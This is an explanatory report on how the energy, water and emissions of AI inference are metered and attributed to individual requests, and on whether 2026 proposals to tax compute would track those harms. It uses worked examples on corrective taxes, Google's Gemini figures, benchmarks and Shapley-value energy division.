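# Measuring the energy, water and emissions of AI inference, and whether compute could be taxed on them

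## What is measured and what would be taxed

AI services run in data centres, buildings full of computers that turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Power stations emit carbon dioxide to supply that electricity, and many data centres evaporate water to remove the heat. Running a trained model to answer a request is called *inference*, and each request adds a little to these totals. *Training* is the earlier stage, in which a developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through the model to set its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its answers. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs money with every request.

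In 2026 several American politicians, economists and research groups proposed taxes on AI computing, some citing its energy use and emissions. In *Warren for TIME* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a tax on the energy that data centres use, and other Democrats drafted taxes on data-centre operators or on the output of AI models. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists separate taxes on data-centre electricity, emissions and water among the options. Virginia's lawmakers had by then approved what *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data-centre electricity use. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voters backed some restriction on data centres in all but one of 41 local ballot measures. In *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026), Lauren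 Bridges, a media scholar at the University of Virginia, says the party might now pursue direct taxes on data centres as well as rules for environmental monitoring and reporting. Federal legislation remains uncertain because the president is a Republican.

### The path of one request

When someone types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the phone and the network use some electricity, which AI companies normally leave out of their figures. At the data centre, software splits the question into *tokens*, the units that a language model takes in and puts out. A token is roughly a short word or part of one, and providers bill business customers by the token. The count is usually higher than for the question alone, because the software adds the company's standing instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation.

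A host computer, a fairly ordinary server with general-purpose processors and memory, receives the tokens and passes them to *accelerators*, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI work. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so operators spread its parameters over several, which work on each request together. They process the question's tokens more or less in one go, then produce the reply one token at a time, with a pass through the model for each. A long reply therefore takes more energy than a short one. Many current models also generate long stretches of intermediate working that the user may never see, and an AI agent repeats the whole cycle at each of the many steps in its task.

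The same accelerators serve many people's requests at once, so no meter measures the electricity used by a single question. The company also keeps spare machines switched on, with the model loaded, in case demand jumps or a server fails. These machines use electricity while idle, and anyone calculating the energy of a question has to decide whether to include a share of it.

The building also uses energy and water. Power equipment loses some electricity in converting it to the voltage the chips need, and fans, pumps and chillers use more to remove the heat. Cooling towers evaporate water on site, and many power stations, which may be far away, use water for their own cooling. Most of the carbon dioxide also comes from those power stations, although some data centres now burn gas on the premises. The same question causes far more emissions on a grid supplied by coal than on one supplied by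 hydroelectric dams. Making the chips and servers also took energy and water, and a complete account includes a small share of that for each request.

"The energy of a request" can mean the energy used by the accelerators alone, or it can also include other equipment, such as spare servers and chillers. Training energy is harder to include, because assigning a share of it to one request means guessing how many requests the model will answer before its owner retires it.

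Electricity suppliers bill by the *kilowatt-hour* (kWh). A 1,000-watt space heater uses one kWh in an hour, and a 10-watt LED bulb takes 100 hours to use the same amount. A *watt-hour* (Wh) is a thousandth of a kWh, which the bulb uses in six minutes. Watts measure how fast a device uses energy, and watt-hours measure how much it has used. People often confuse the two in debates about data centres because proposed laws tend to classify sites by power. One bill that Edwards mentions, the GRID Savings Act, would apply to data centres that demand at least 150 megawatts. A site drawing 150 megawatts uses 150,000 kWh every hour, about what fourteen average American homes use in a year. The utility can read a site's total use off a meter, but estimating the energy used by a single chatbot reply from that total takes a chain of assumptions.

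### External costs and corrective taxes

An *external cost*, or externality, is a cost that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller and is not included in the price. Smoke is the textbook example, and the economist Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920, used it too.

Suppose a brickworks fires bricks for $100 a batch and sells them at that price. The smoke from each batch costs the neighbours $30 in cleaning. A builder would pay up to $150 for a batch, a farmer up to $120 and a gardener up to $105, so they each buy one. They gain $50, $20 and $5, or $75 together, but the neighbours lose $90, so the town is $15 worse off.

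A *corrective tax*, or Pigouvian tax, equals the external cost of one more unit. A tax of $30 a batch raises the price to $130, and only the builder still buys. The builder gains $20 and the $30 in tax offsets the neighbours' $30 loss, so the town as a whole is $20 better off. A $10 tax is too low, because the farmer still buys a batch that is worth $120 to him but costs $130 including the smoke. A $60 tax is too high, because it stops even the builder, who values the bricks at more than their full cost.

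Now suppose a filter that costs $12 a batch removes all the smoke. Whether the owner installs it depends on the *tax base*, the quantity being taxed. If the town taxes batches, the filter doesn't lower the tax, so the owner has no reason to install it. If the town instead taxes smoke, at the same $30 for a batch's worth, the owner pays $12 for the filter to avoid $30 in tax and sells at $112, and both the builder and the farmer buy.

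| Tax | Who buys | Buyers' gain | Tax collected | Neighbours' loss | Town's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Builder, farmer, gardener | $75 | $0 | $90 | −$15 |
| $10 per batch | Builder, farmer | $50 | $20 | $60 | $10 |
| $30 per batch | Builder | $20 | $30 | $30 | $20 |
| $60 per batch | Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $30 on a batch's smoke, filter available | Builder, farmer | $46 | $0 | $0 | $46 |

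Taxing the smoke gives the best result but raises no money, and smoke is harder to measure than bricks are to count. In AI, tokens correspond to the bricks and emissions to the smoke, with kilowatt-hours somewhere in between.

Ben Jones of the University of New Mexico and colleagues found that each dollar of bitcoin value created in 2018 caused 49 cents of climate and health damage in the United States, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Could Crypto Mining Taxes in The US Help Save The Planet*. The White House (2023) proposed an excise tax on cryptocurrency mining, citing its economic and environmental costs, but Congress did not adopt it. Mining is easier to measure than AI inference because nearly all the electricity metered at a mining site goes to mining, while a data centre may run AI models alongside email, video and company databases.

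Some complaints about data centres do not describe external costs in this sense. Faivre and Cen count rising electricity and water bills for nearby residents as external costs, citing an Ohio utility that told households to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of data-centre demand. When higher demand raises a price, the increase is ordinarily a transfer from customers to suppliers, and many economists would not tax it as pollution. The complaint is stronger when a utility builds grid equipment for a data centre and charges everyone for it. Ohio's regulators addressed this through electricity contracts that make large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. Carbon emissions are a much clearer external cost, except where power stations already pay for them. Faivre and Cen warn that a second charge there would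 count the same harm twice.

There are two main objections to a separate charge on AI. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht accepts the corrective rule but thinks computing may also bring benefits that its buyers do not pay for, which would justify a subsidy. For example, chip makers improve with practice, and everyone who later buys cheaper chips gains. This is a good argument against taxing computing itself but a weaker one against charging for emissions, because a government can subsidise chips and still charge for the carbon from the power station. The policy newsletter Slow Boring, in *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?*, points out that data centres are not a unique environmental hazard. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a data centre's power supply does the same damage as a tonne from a steelworks, so the textbook remedy would charge both. A charge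 on AI alone is a second-best measure for places without a general carbon price.

### Charging for harm and raising money

Most of the compute taxes proposed in 2026 have purposes other than protecting the environment. Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed* lists supporters' reasons for a "compute tax" as offsetting job losses, slowing automation and raising revenue, and does not mention the environment. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a surcharge on inference at the point of sale because automation threatens governments' tax revenue and people's living standards. A count of tokens is enough for that purpose, and providers already keep one for billing. The House bill that Osmonbekov (2026) described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* would raise its rates as unemployment rises, whether the electricity used is clean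 or dirty.

Proposals cause confusion when they cite environmental harm but tax something else. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), written for Senator Ron Wyden, cites higher energy prices and drained resources but would tax operators' gross receipts, so an operator that halved its water use would owe no less. When Wyden released draft legislation in October, the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) described the tax as a way to fund help for workers. Warren's tax does fall on energy, but her case for it rests mainly on jobs, inequality and revenue for public services. Her tax uses energy largely as a measure of size, so that bigger data centres pay more.

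The investor Mark Cuban proposed a tax of under 50 cents per million tokens, which he said would both raise roughly $10 billion a year and push AI companies to use less energy, according to Stocktwits' *Billionaire Mark Cuban Says Crypto's Biggest Players Now Want More Regulation* (2026). At that rate, raising $10 billion would require taxing more than 20 quadrillion tokens a year. A company that moved to chips using half the energy per token would pay the same tax, so the tax could save energy only by reducing the number of tokens produced, which would also reduce the revenue it raises.

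Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center see this conflict throughout the debate. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, they complain that lawmakers started choosing a tax before settling what they wanted it to do. They argue that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, and that one that raises serious money probably does little to slow AI down. They would prefer to tax income from capital more effectively. The conflict is real for anyone who wants revenue, but for a corrective tax a shrinking base is a sign of success. In the brickworks example, the town gained most with the filter, even though it collected no tax.

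One way to tell the aims apart is to ask what would lower the rate. If the grid became entirely clean, a carbon charge should fall to nearly nothing, while a tax meant to pay for retraining would stay the same. The proceeds of a corrective tax can still go to displaced workers, or to the oversight of AI that Faivre and Cen would like taxes to fund. But only a charge for environmental harm requires measuring that harm. A revenue tax on electricity requires only metering the electricity used, so even a tenfold error in the estimate of emissions per kilowatt-hour would not affect it.

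### Measurement and avoidance

A tax on harm depends on whether anyone can measure the harm at the level being taxed. Faivre and Cen call electricity and water easy to measure because utilities already record them, which is largely true for a whole building. They find it much harder to separate AI's share from that of the building's other work. Taxing each token or request is harder still, because someone must divide the use of shared chips, spare machines and cooling among millions of users, usually with information that only the provider has. Yet a charge at that level is the one a user would notice when choosing between a short answer from a small model and a long one from a large model.

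The other test is whether companies could avoid the charge by moving. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Roll Call for *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that if the United States taxes AI, "it goes elsewhere". Inference is easier to move than most industries, because a computer in another country can answer a question typed in Ohio within seconds. Wyden's staff took this possibility seriously enough to write a rule for data centres in space. Moving the computing would at least reduce demand for water in the place it leaves. But carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a charge that drove AI work to a coal-heavy grid abroad could raise less money than planned and harm the climate more than having no charge.

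## Metering the energy of AI servers

A tax on AI's energy use requires a meter reading, and an AI data centre has meters at several points between the grid and the chip. A meter near the grid measures the energy of the whole site, including work unrelated to AI, while a meter on the chip isolates the AI work but leaves out much of the supporting equipment.

### From the grid to the chip

In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta describe this chain of meters at one of the company's sites, which draws 150 megawatts and holds about 83,000 Nvidia GPUs. Electricity comes in from the grid through main switchboards rated at about 3 megawatts each. It then passes through smaller switchboards to 197.5-kilowatt panels, which supply the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers. The utility's meter records what the whole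 site draws from the grid, including power for cooling, storage, ordinary servers and the network between the GPUs, which takes 8–9% of the power. It doesn't record any power that a site generates for itself.

Operators measure a site's energy overhead by its *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the site's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site that takes in 110 kWh for every 100 kWh that reaches the computers has a PUE of 1.1. *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025) gives an average of 1.09 for Google's data centres. PUE changes with the weather. At the Meta site, cooling took more power in summer and briefly exceeded the planned level at times, so an annual average PUE understates the overhead on a hot afternoon.

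Closer to the computers, the power supply units in each rack contain small metering circuits. Meta's engineers compared their readings with those from an oscilloscope on the rack's input and from sensors in the panels upstream, and found that the power supplies consistently read too high. Ardestani and colleagues suspect that this is caused by the way the units average their readings and by a deliberately cautious design, since a reading that is too low could lead someone to overload a circuit. They now use the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which matches the panel sensors best. The bias is harmless for protecting circuit breakers, but a tax based on the uncorrected readings would overcharge the operator.

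Many servers also report their total power through a built-in management controller. These meters can be accurate. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports errors within 5% on one AMD-based supercomputer and within 1% on another. But the controller measures the whole machine, which may be running several users' jobs. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) found that the controller of a shared machine overstated one job's energy about 11-fold. When the job had another machine to itself, the controller recorded 210.9 kilojoules and the GPU's own sensor recorded 54.5 (3.6 kilojoules make one watt-hour). The difference went to seven idle GPUs, the host processor and the fans. Both readings may be right, and the choice between them depends on whether the idle GPUs should count toward the job's energy use.

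The GPU's own sensor is the most convenient meter. Current enters the chip's circuit board through a resistor of known, very small resistance, and a monitoring circuit measures the voltage across it to calculate the power. Anyone running a program on the machine can read the result through Nvidia's software. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) examined these sensors on more than 70 GPUs and checked those that were physically accessible against an external meter. Nvidia's documentation gave the accuracy as within 5 watts, but the study found errors of roughly 5%, or up to 35 watts on a 700-watt chip.

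Timing caused much larger errors. On the A100 and H100, two widely used data-centre GPUs, the sensor averages power over 25 milliseconds out of every 100 and does not measure the rest. When Yang and colleagues ran nine test programs once each and used the uncorrected readings, the energy figures were off by 39% on average. When they repeated each program for several seconds, staggered the repeats and discarded the start-up period, the average error fell to 4.9%, about the tolerance of the resistor.

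The sensor takes a huge number of samples on a server that answers requests all day, so the gaps between them should matter far less than in a short test. The resistor errors may also partly cancel across thousands of chips, although Yang and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed. Nvidia's GPUs can report a running total of energy, like a household meter. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies on that counter because one-second averages of power blur short bursts of work. For the host's processor, *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a 99% correlation between Intel's built-in counter and power at the plug. This suggests that the counter tracks changes in power well, but it is weaker evidence that the level is right, since a counter that always read 20% low would correlate just as well.

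The power that a chip sensor leaves out is larger than its measurement error. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the GPUs, the processors and the whole server at once, on a machine with two Nvidia GPUs. While a 27-billion-parameter model worked through software-engineering tasks, the server drew 1,406 watts on average. The GPUs used 785 watts, the processors 333, the memory 14, and fans, power conversion and other parts 274. Across three kinds of work, the GPU readings missed between 41% and 45% of the server's power.

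An operator can correct for much of this. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) checked two machines against external meters and found that total power followed the GPU reading almost perfectly, plus a constant amount for the rest of the computer. One calibration per type of machine might be enough, but the correction differs between types. GPUs typically account for more than 70% of the power in Meta's racks, compared with 55–59% in the server that Luo and colleagues tested, which had two high-power processors for two GPUs.

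Software estimates are a poor substitute for a meter. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) tested CodeCarbon, a popular tool that adds up readings from a computer's processors, on a workstation plugged into a cheap wall meter, with a camera recording the meter's display. CodeCarbon's figures were consistently too low across 50 models, by up to 40%. Multiplying a chip's rated power by its running time tends to give figures that are too high, because chips seldom run at their maximum. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that this method overstated GPU energy by up to 4.1 times.

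### Google's measurement of Gemini

Few companies have published energy readings from a working AI service. Google did so in August 2025, when *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported the energy used by text prompts to the company's Gemini assistant that May. The researchers first listed every model that serves the app, including supporting models that classify prompts or route them to other models. They then used internal records to match each model to its computing jobs, and each job to particular machines. They measured those machines' power at the power supplies, with separate readings for the accelerators and the host. They also recorded how long each machine was assigned to a model and how much of that time it was idle.

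The table below gives their formulas and applies them to an invented machine. The machine draws 5 kilowatts on average over 24 hours, 3.5 for the accelerators and 1.5 for the host. It is idle for 5 of those hours, when it draws 2.2 kilowatts. The site's PUE is 1.1, and the machine answers 550,000 prompts. In practice, Google adds up the results for every machine and hour, over a day or longer, before dividing by the number of prompts.

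| Component | Formula | Invented machine, kWh | Per prompt, Wh | Google's result, Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | average power × assigned hours × PUE | 132 | 0.240 | 0.24 |
| Overhead | average power × assigned hours × (PUE − 1) | 12 | 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Idle machines | idle power × idle hours | 11 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| Active machines | total − overhead − idle | 109 | 0.198 | 0.20 |
| of which accelerators | active × accelerators' share of power | 76.3 | 0.139 | 0.14 |
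| of which processor and memory | active × host's share of power | 32.7 | 0.059 | 0.06 |

Sensor measurements are the easy part of this work. The calculation also depends on records linking a model to its jobs and machines, which only Google has. Vahdat and Dean, two of the company's senior engineers, note in their summary that no independent party had verified the data.

A figure's *measurement boundary* is the list of equipment and activities it includes. Google's boundary is wide. It includes idle capacity, which published estimates count less often than anything else on Google's list. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiled 134 published estimates of the energy of AI tasks and found that only one counts idle machines in full.

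To show the effect of the boundary, Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure, 0.10 Wh. Vahdat and Dean describe it as counting only the active accelerators, but it also covers only prompts handled in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, to imitate a laboratory test on busy chips. Across all the data centres, the accelerators alone use 0.14 Wh. Choosing the best sites therefore accounts for a factor of 1.4 in the 2.4-fold gap, and leaving out the host, the idle machines and the overhead accounts for the other factor of 1.7.

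Bahi uses Google's factor of 1.72 to scale up published figures that cover only accelerators, and 1.13, the median PUE among the sources, for those that cover whole servers. These are sensible defaults, but the 1.72 reflects Google's own machines. The server that Luo and colleagues tested would need a factor of 1.7 to 1.8 just to get from the GPUs to the whole machine, before adding any cooling or idle capacity. MIT Technology Review applied an earlier rule of thumb, which doubles the GPU figure.

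Google's boundary leaves out training, data storage, networks outside its data centres and users' devices. Elsworth and colleagues also omit the network inside the data centres, which they estimate to be negligible for a text prompt. The figure covers text prompts, not images or video. Mytton adds in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that the figure excludes other Google AI products, such as the AI answers in Google Search, and that Google never precisely defines a "prompt". Google used average conversion factors to derive carbon and water figures from the same energy data.

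### Why a median cannot give a total

Elsworth and colleagues calculated the 0.24 Wh for the "median" prompt by ranking models rather than individual prompts. They worked out each model's mean energy per prompt, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and counted prompts up that list until they reached half of the day's total. The published figure is the mean for the model that served that middle prompt. They preferred this to an overall mean because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. Some involve very many tokens, and others go to models that few people are using, whose machines are underused.

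This is a fair way to describe a typical prompt, but a tax has to count the untypical ones as well. Suppose a provider runs three models and answers 100 million prompts in a day:

| Model (invented) | Prompts, millions | Mean energy per prompt, Wh | Total energy, MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Medium | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Large | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| All | 100 | 1.42 | 142 |

The middle prompt went to the small model, so Google's method would give a median of 0.2 Wh. Over 100 million prompts, that comes to 20 megawatt-hours (MWh, thousands of kWh), a seventh of the true total. If the large model used twice as much energy per prompt, the total would rise to 242 MWh but the median would stay the same. If 11 million prompts shifted from the small model to the medium one, the median would rise fivefold but the total only 6%. A tax based on the median would therefore track total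 energy use poorly.

A tax therefore needs the mean or, more simply, the total. Google's method produces a total for each model before dividing by prompts, so a company that can publish the median can also report the total. Mytton would also like higher percentiles and figures per token, since the median alone could hide the heaviest use.

The median energy per prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The improvements they list include smaller models, such as Gemini Flash, that are trained using larger ones. A provider that sends everyday questions to a small model will see its median drop sharply, but its total energy use can still grow if people ask more questions or hand over longer tasks. The fall is therefore good evidence that an ordinary prompt needed much less energy by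 the end of that year, but weak evidence about total electricity use.

### Laboratory benchmarks

Outside researchers cannot meter Google's servers, but they can download open models and measure the energy the models use on their own machines. The two main benchmarks of this kind are AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, leads the AI Energy Score project, and ML.ENERGY comes from the University of Michigan. Both measure mainly GPU energy. They differ most in how many requests the GPUs handle at once.

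Handling many requests together, or *batching*, saves energy because a working server draws a lot of power however little it produces. Luo and colleagues sent conversations to their server at different rates. At one request a second, it drew 1,185 watts and produced 401 tokens a second. At sixteen requests a second, it drew 1,375 watts and produced 1,494 tokens a second. Power rose by 16% and output almost fourfold, so the energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2. A single AI agent working through software tasks on the same server used 63 times as much energy per output token as the busiest chat service. The agent had no other requests to share the server with, it reread a growing record of its own work at each step, and the GPUs sat nearly idle while it ran tests. Each task used about 830 Wh.

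AI Energy Score tests every model on the same type of chip, Nvidia's H100, with a batch size of one. This makes models easy to compare, but a batch size of one is an inefficient way to run a service. Fortune (2025) reported that in the December 2025 edition, models that reason at length before answering used 30 times as much energy on average as models without that ability or with it switched off.

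ML.ENERGY is meant to imitate a busy commercial service instead. Chung, Liu and colleagues submit a large set of realistic requests and wait until the server is processing as many at once as its settings allow. They measure only during this steady state, leaving out the start and end of the run, when the batch is smaller. Dividing the energy used in that period by the tokens produced gives the energy per token. Multiplying this by the average number of tokens in a reply gives the energy per request, which is a simple way to divide a shared batch's energy among its requests. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of this research, credits AI Energy Score with comparability and ML.ENERGY with coming closer to real-world values.

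Version 3.0 of ML.ENERGY, announced in February (The ML.ENERGY Newsletter, *Release*, 2026), added newer open models, a problem-solving test for models that reason, and Nvidia's B200 chip. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), published alongside it, reports measurements of 46 models in 1,858 configurations. Larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five but slowed replies. Problem-solving answers used 25 times as much energy on average as ordinary chat replies, about 1.3 Wh compared with 0.05 Wh. They contained ten times as many tokens, and each token also used more energy because long answers fill the chip's memory, so it can handle fewer requests at a time.

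That last effect disappears when a server handles one request at a time. Luo and colleagues tested reasoning this way and found that switching it on lengthened the answers by 21–75% but changed the energy per token by less than 1%. A benchmark with a batch size of one therefore misses part of the extra energy that reasoning uses in a busy service, while overstating the energy per token.

These choices lead to very different estimates for the same model. Elsworth and colleagues compared two measurement approaches for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. One gave about 0.28 Wh per prompt and the other about 1.7 Wh. Batch size could explain most of this sixfold gap, given its three- to fivefold effect in the ML.ENERGY data, and differences in the equipment counted could account for the rest. Both figures may be accurate for what the researchers ran. But if a tax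 assumed a standard amount of energy for each prompt to this model, a provider's bill would be about six times as high with the second figure as with the first.

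## Dividing a shared server's energy among requests

Even a perfect meter on a server gives one reading for all the requests the server is handling. Dividing that reading among the requests, which engineers call *attribution*, requires choosing a rule, and one sensible rule can give a request several times as much energy as another. Part of the division has a physical basis, because some requests make the chips work harder than others. The rest is a convention, like splitting a taxi fare among passengers who get out at different stops.

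### What requests share

A model's parameters, or weights, are stored in the accelerators' memory. In each pass through the model, the accelerators read the weights once and use them to process tokens from every request in the batch.

The chip processes a prompt's tokens together but generates the reply one token at a time. The first phase, *prefill*, is limited by the speed of the chip's arithmetic, as *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains, so the chip draws high power for a short time. The second phase, *decode*, is limited by memory speed, because the chip has to read the weights and a stored record of the conversation again for every token. The chip therefore draws less power during decode but keeps working for hundreds of passes.

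A server can process thousands of prompt tokens in one reading of the model's weights, but each token of a reply needs a separate reading, which it can share only with other requests. Reply tokens therefore usually take more energy than prompt tokens, but the ratio depends on the batch size. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, on an Nvidia H100. Generating one token for a single request used 2.66 joules. Generating one token for each of 256 requests in the same pass used 9.15 joules, or 0.036 joules per token, about 74 times less.

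Some estimates still use a fixed ratio between the energy of a reply token and that of a prompt token. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (Johnson, 2026) assumes that a reply token takes three to five times as much energy, which can hold only over some range of batch sizes. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) instead lets the energy per reply token vary with the batch. If a reply token takes ten times as much energy as a prompt token, reading the prompt takes most of the energy whenever the prompt is more than ten times as long as the reply. AI agents, which send long prompts and often get short replies, easily pass that point on a busy server.

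### Two requests and six answers

Suppose a GPU answers two requests together. Anna pastes in a long report and asks for a short summary, so her request has 7,000 prompt tokens and 100 reply tokens. Ben's request has 500 prompt tokens and 400 reply tokens. Each pass takes 2 joules to read the weights. Each prompt token takes another 0.02 joules, and each reply token another 0.1 joules.

The first pass processes both prompts and produces the first token of each reply. Anna's request therefore takes part in 100 passes and Ben's in 400, including all 100 of Anna's. Reading the weights 400 times uses 800 joules. Anna's tokens add 150 joules and Ben's add 50, so the GPU uses a total of 1,000 joules, or about 0.28 watt-hours.

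| Rule for dividing 1,000 joules | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 500 | 500 |
| By tokens, all counting the same | 888 | 112 |
| By tokens, with a reply token counting as five | 750 | 250 |
| By time on the GPU (0.9 and 3.15 seconds) | 222 | 778 |
| By the energy each would use alone | 292 | 708 |
| Shapley value | 250 | 750 |

All but one of these rules have some use in practice. For Google's Gemini figure, Elsworth and colleagues divide each model's energy equally among its prompts. The ML.ENERGY benchmark divides energy by the number of tokens. Counting a reply token as five prompt tokens roughly follows the prices OpenAI and Anthropic charge. This rule still gives Anna three-quarters of the energy, because it ignores the 300 passes the GPU made for Ben alone.

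Dividing by time assigns most of the energy to Ben, but it also assigns extra energy to requests that are waiting while the chip reads someone else's long prompt. In one run on the H100, a pass that read a 7,142-token prompt took 158 milliseconds, compared with 6.7 for an ordinary pass, and the other requests in the batch had to wait. *LLMVisor* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by estimating how much each request lengthens a pass, using its tokens and the stored record that the chip has to read for it.

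If the GPU served the two requests separately, Anna's would use 350 joules and Ben's 850, a total of 1,200. The fifth rule scales both figures down by a sixth to match the 1,000 joules the GPU used to serve them together. This looks fair, but a provider would have to run every request a second time to apply it.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, gives each request the average of the extra energy it adds over every possible order of the requests. If Anna's request comes first, it adds 350 joules and Ben's then adds 650. If Ben's comes first, it adds 850 and Anna's then adds 150. Averaging over the two orders gives Anna 250 joules and Ben 750. This is the only rule with four properties that most people would want: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable requests get equal shares, a request that never adds energy gets no share, and the shares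 for two separate jobs add up to the shares for both jobs together.

The Shapley value, which researchers treat as the fair way to divide the energy, is a convention. A corrective tax should equal the harm from one more unit, which can be small for a request added to a batch. With Ben's request already running, Anna's adds 150 joules, and with hers already running, his adds 650. Assigning each of them only the energy they added would account for 800 joules and leave out the 200 used by the weight readings they shared. The Shapley value includes those 200 joules by adding 100 to each person's share. The result also depends on whether the energy is divided among requests or among people. If Anna had three requests in a pass and Ben had one, her share of the energy for reading the weights would be three-quarters if divided by request and half if divided by person.

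### Testing the rules on real servers

To calculate Shapley values for real requests, researchers need to know how much energy every possible subset of them would use. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, measured this with a system called JouleShare, which ran all 255 possible combinations of eight requests on a GPU and subtracted the GPU's idle power. They did this for five groups of requests in each of 16 runs, which paired four small open models with four kinds of work, such as chat and questions about long documents. They also repeated everything with the requests arriving half a second apart, because a live service lets requests join and leave the batch between passes.

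They scored each rule by adding up the absolute differences, in joules, between the energy it assigned to each request and that request's Shapley share, then dividing by the energy of the batch. The score is 0 for a perfect match and 2 when all the energy goes to the wrong requests. Half the score is the fraction of the energy assigned to the wrong requests, because each misplaced joule counts twice, once for the request that gets too much and once for the request that gets too little. In Anna and Ben's case, counting a reply token as five misses each share by 500 joules, which gives a score of 1 and means half the energy is assigned to the wrong request.

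Dividing the energy by tokens had an average error of 0.440 when the requests started together and 0.458 when they arrived at intervals, meaning that it assigned 22% and 23% of the energy to the wrong requests. The error was smallest for chat, where requests resemble one another, and reached 0.9 for some mixtures of short and long prompts. In the worst batch, this method assigned 2,528 of the 3,601 joules to a request with an 8,254-token prompt, whose Shapley share was 975.

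The team then fitted a simple formula, JCalib, to the measured shares. It needs only token counts, and it scored 0.116 and 0.177 in the two settings. Its main advantage is that it treats prompt and reply tokens separately. When the researchers merged the two into one count, its error on models it had not been fitted to rose from 0.127 to 0.395. The tests covered GPU energy only, models of up to 14 billion parameters and groups of up to 16 requests, while a commercial server may batch hundreds.

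Checking every combination is impractical at that size, since 32 requests have more than four billion. The November 2026 paper on large batches, by most of the same team, avoids this by using the pattern of energy use in the example above. The researchers confirmed on three generations of Nvidia GPUs that a pass uses a shared amount of energy, mostly to read the weights, plus an amount for each request. Each request's Shapley value is then its own energy plus an equal part of the shared energy in every pass it joins. Anna's share is 150 joules of her own plus half of the 2 joules in each of 100 passes, or 250 joules in total. Their method, StepSplit, takes up to 18 minutes to calibrate for each combination of model and GPU, then needs only the server's log. In a live service, removing one request changes when the others run, so StepSplit also simulates the server's scheduling to work out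 which requests would have shared a pass.

Luo and colleagues checked StepSplit against Shapley values from 529,513 GPU runs. For the larger groups, they estimated these values from samples. For batches of 8 to 256 requests that started together, StepSplit scored between 0.004 and 0.043, and division by tokens scored between 0.134 and 0.613. With staggered arrivals and up to 128 requests, StepSplit scored between 0.005 and 0.064, and division by tokens scored between 0.206 and 0.717. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the method has not yet been shown to work on the biggest commercial systems.

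The same experiments suggest that no fixed amount of energy per token can be right. The shared part ranged from 11% to 90% of a batch's energy, depending on the work. A request's fair share also depends on what else the server is doing, so identical prompts sent at different times can correctly get different figures. When the researchers moved the same 32 requests from a batch of 32 to a batch of 256, the requests' shares fell to between 29% and 86% of their earlier values.

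At least one company, Neuralwatt, already bills customers this way. Its *Scaling AI Responsibly* (2026) dates the energy-based pricing to March, and in June the company began returning a carbon figure with every reply (Neuralwatt, 2026). Neuralwatt divides a server's measured energy according to each request's share of the tokens in progress. In the StepSplit tests, that rule scored between 0.199 and 0.363 on groups of eight requests, so 10% to 18% of the energy would be billed to the wrong request.

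### Energy that no single request causes

Attribution is harder for energy that the server would have used even without any requests. JouleShare leaves out idle power, while StepSplit counts it when the GPU is working but not in the gaps between requests. The choice matters a lot because idle power made up 24% to 46% of the energy that StepSplit divided. Google also counts spare machines and assigns each one to the model it is kept ready to serve.

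Suppose a spare machine uses another 200 joules while the GPU answers Anna and Ben. Leaving out that energy keeps Anna's Shapley share at 250 joules. Dividing it in proportion to their existing shares raises hers to 300, and dividing it equally raises hers to 350. If the provider keeps the spare machine only because Anna pays for a guaranteed fast reply, there is a good argument for assigning her all 200 joules, which raises her share to 450.

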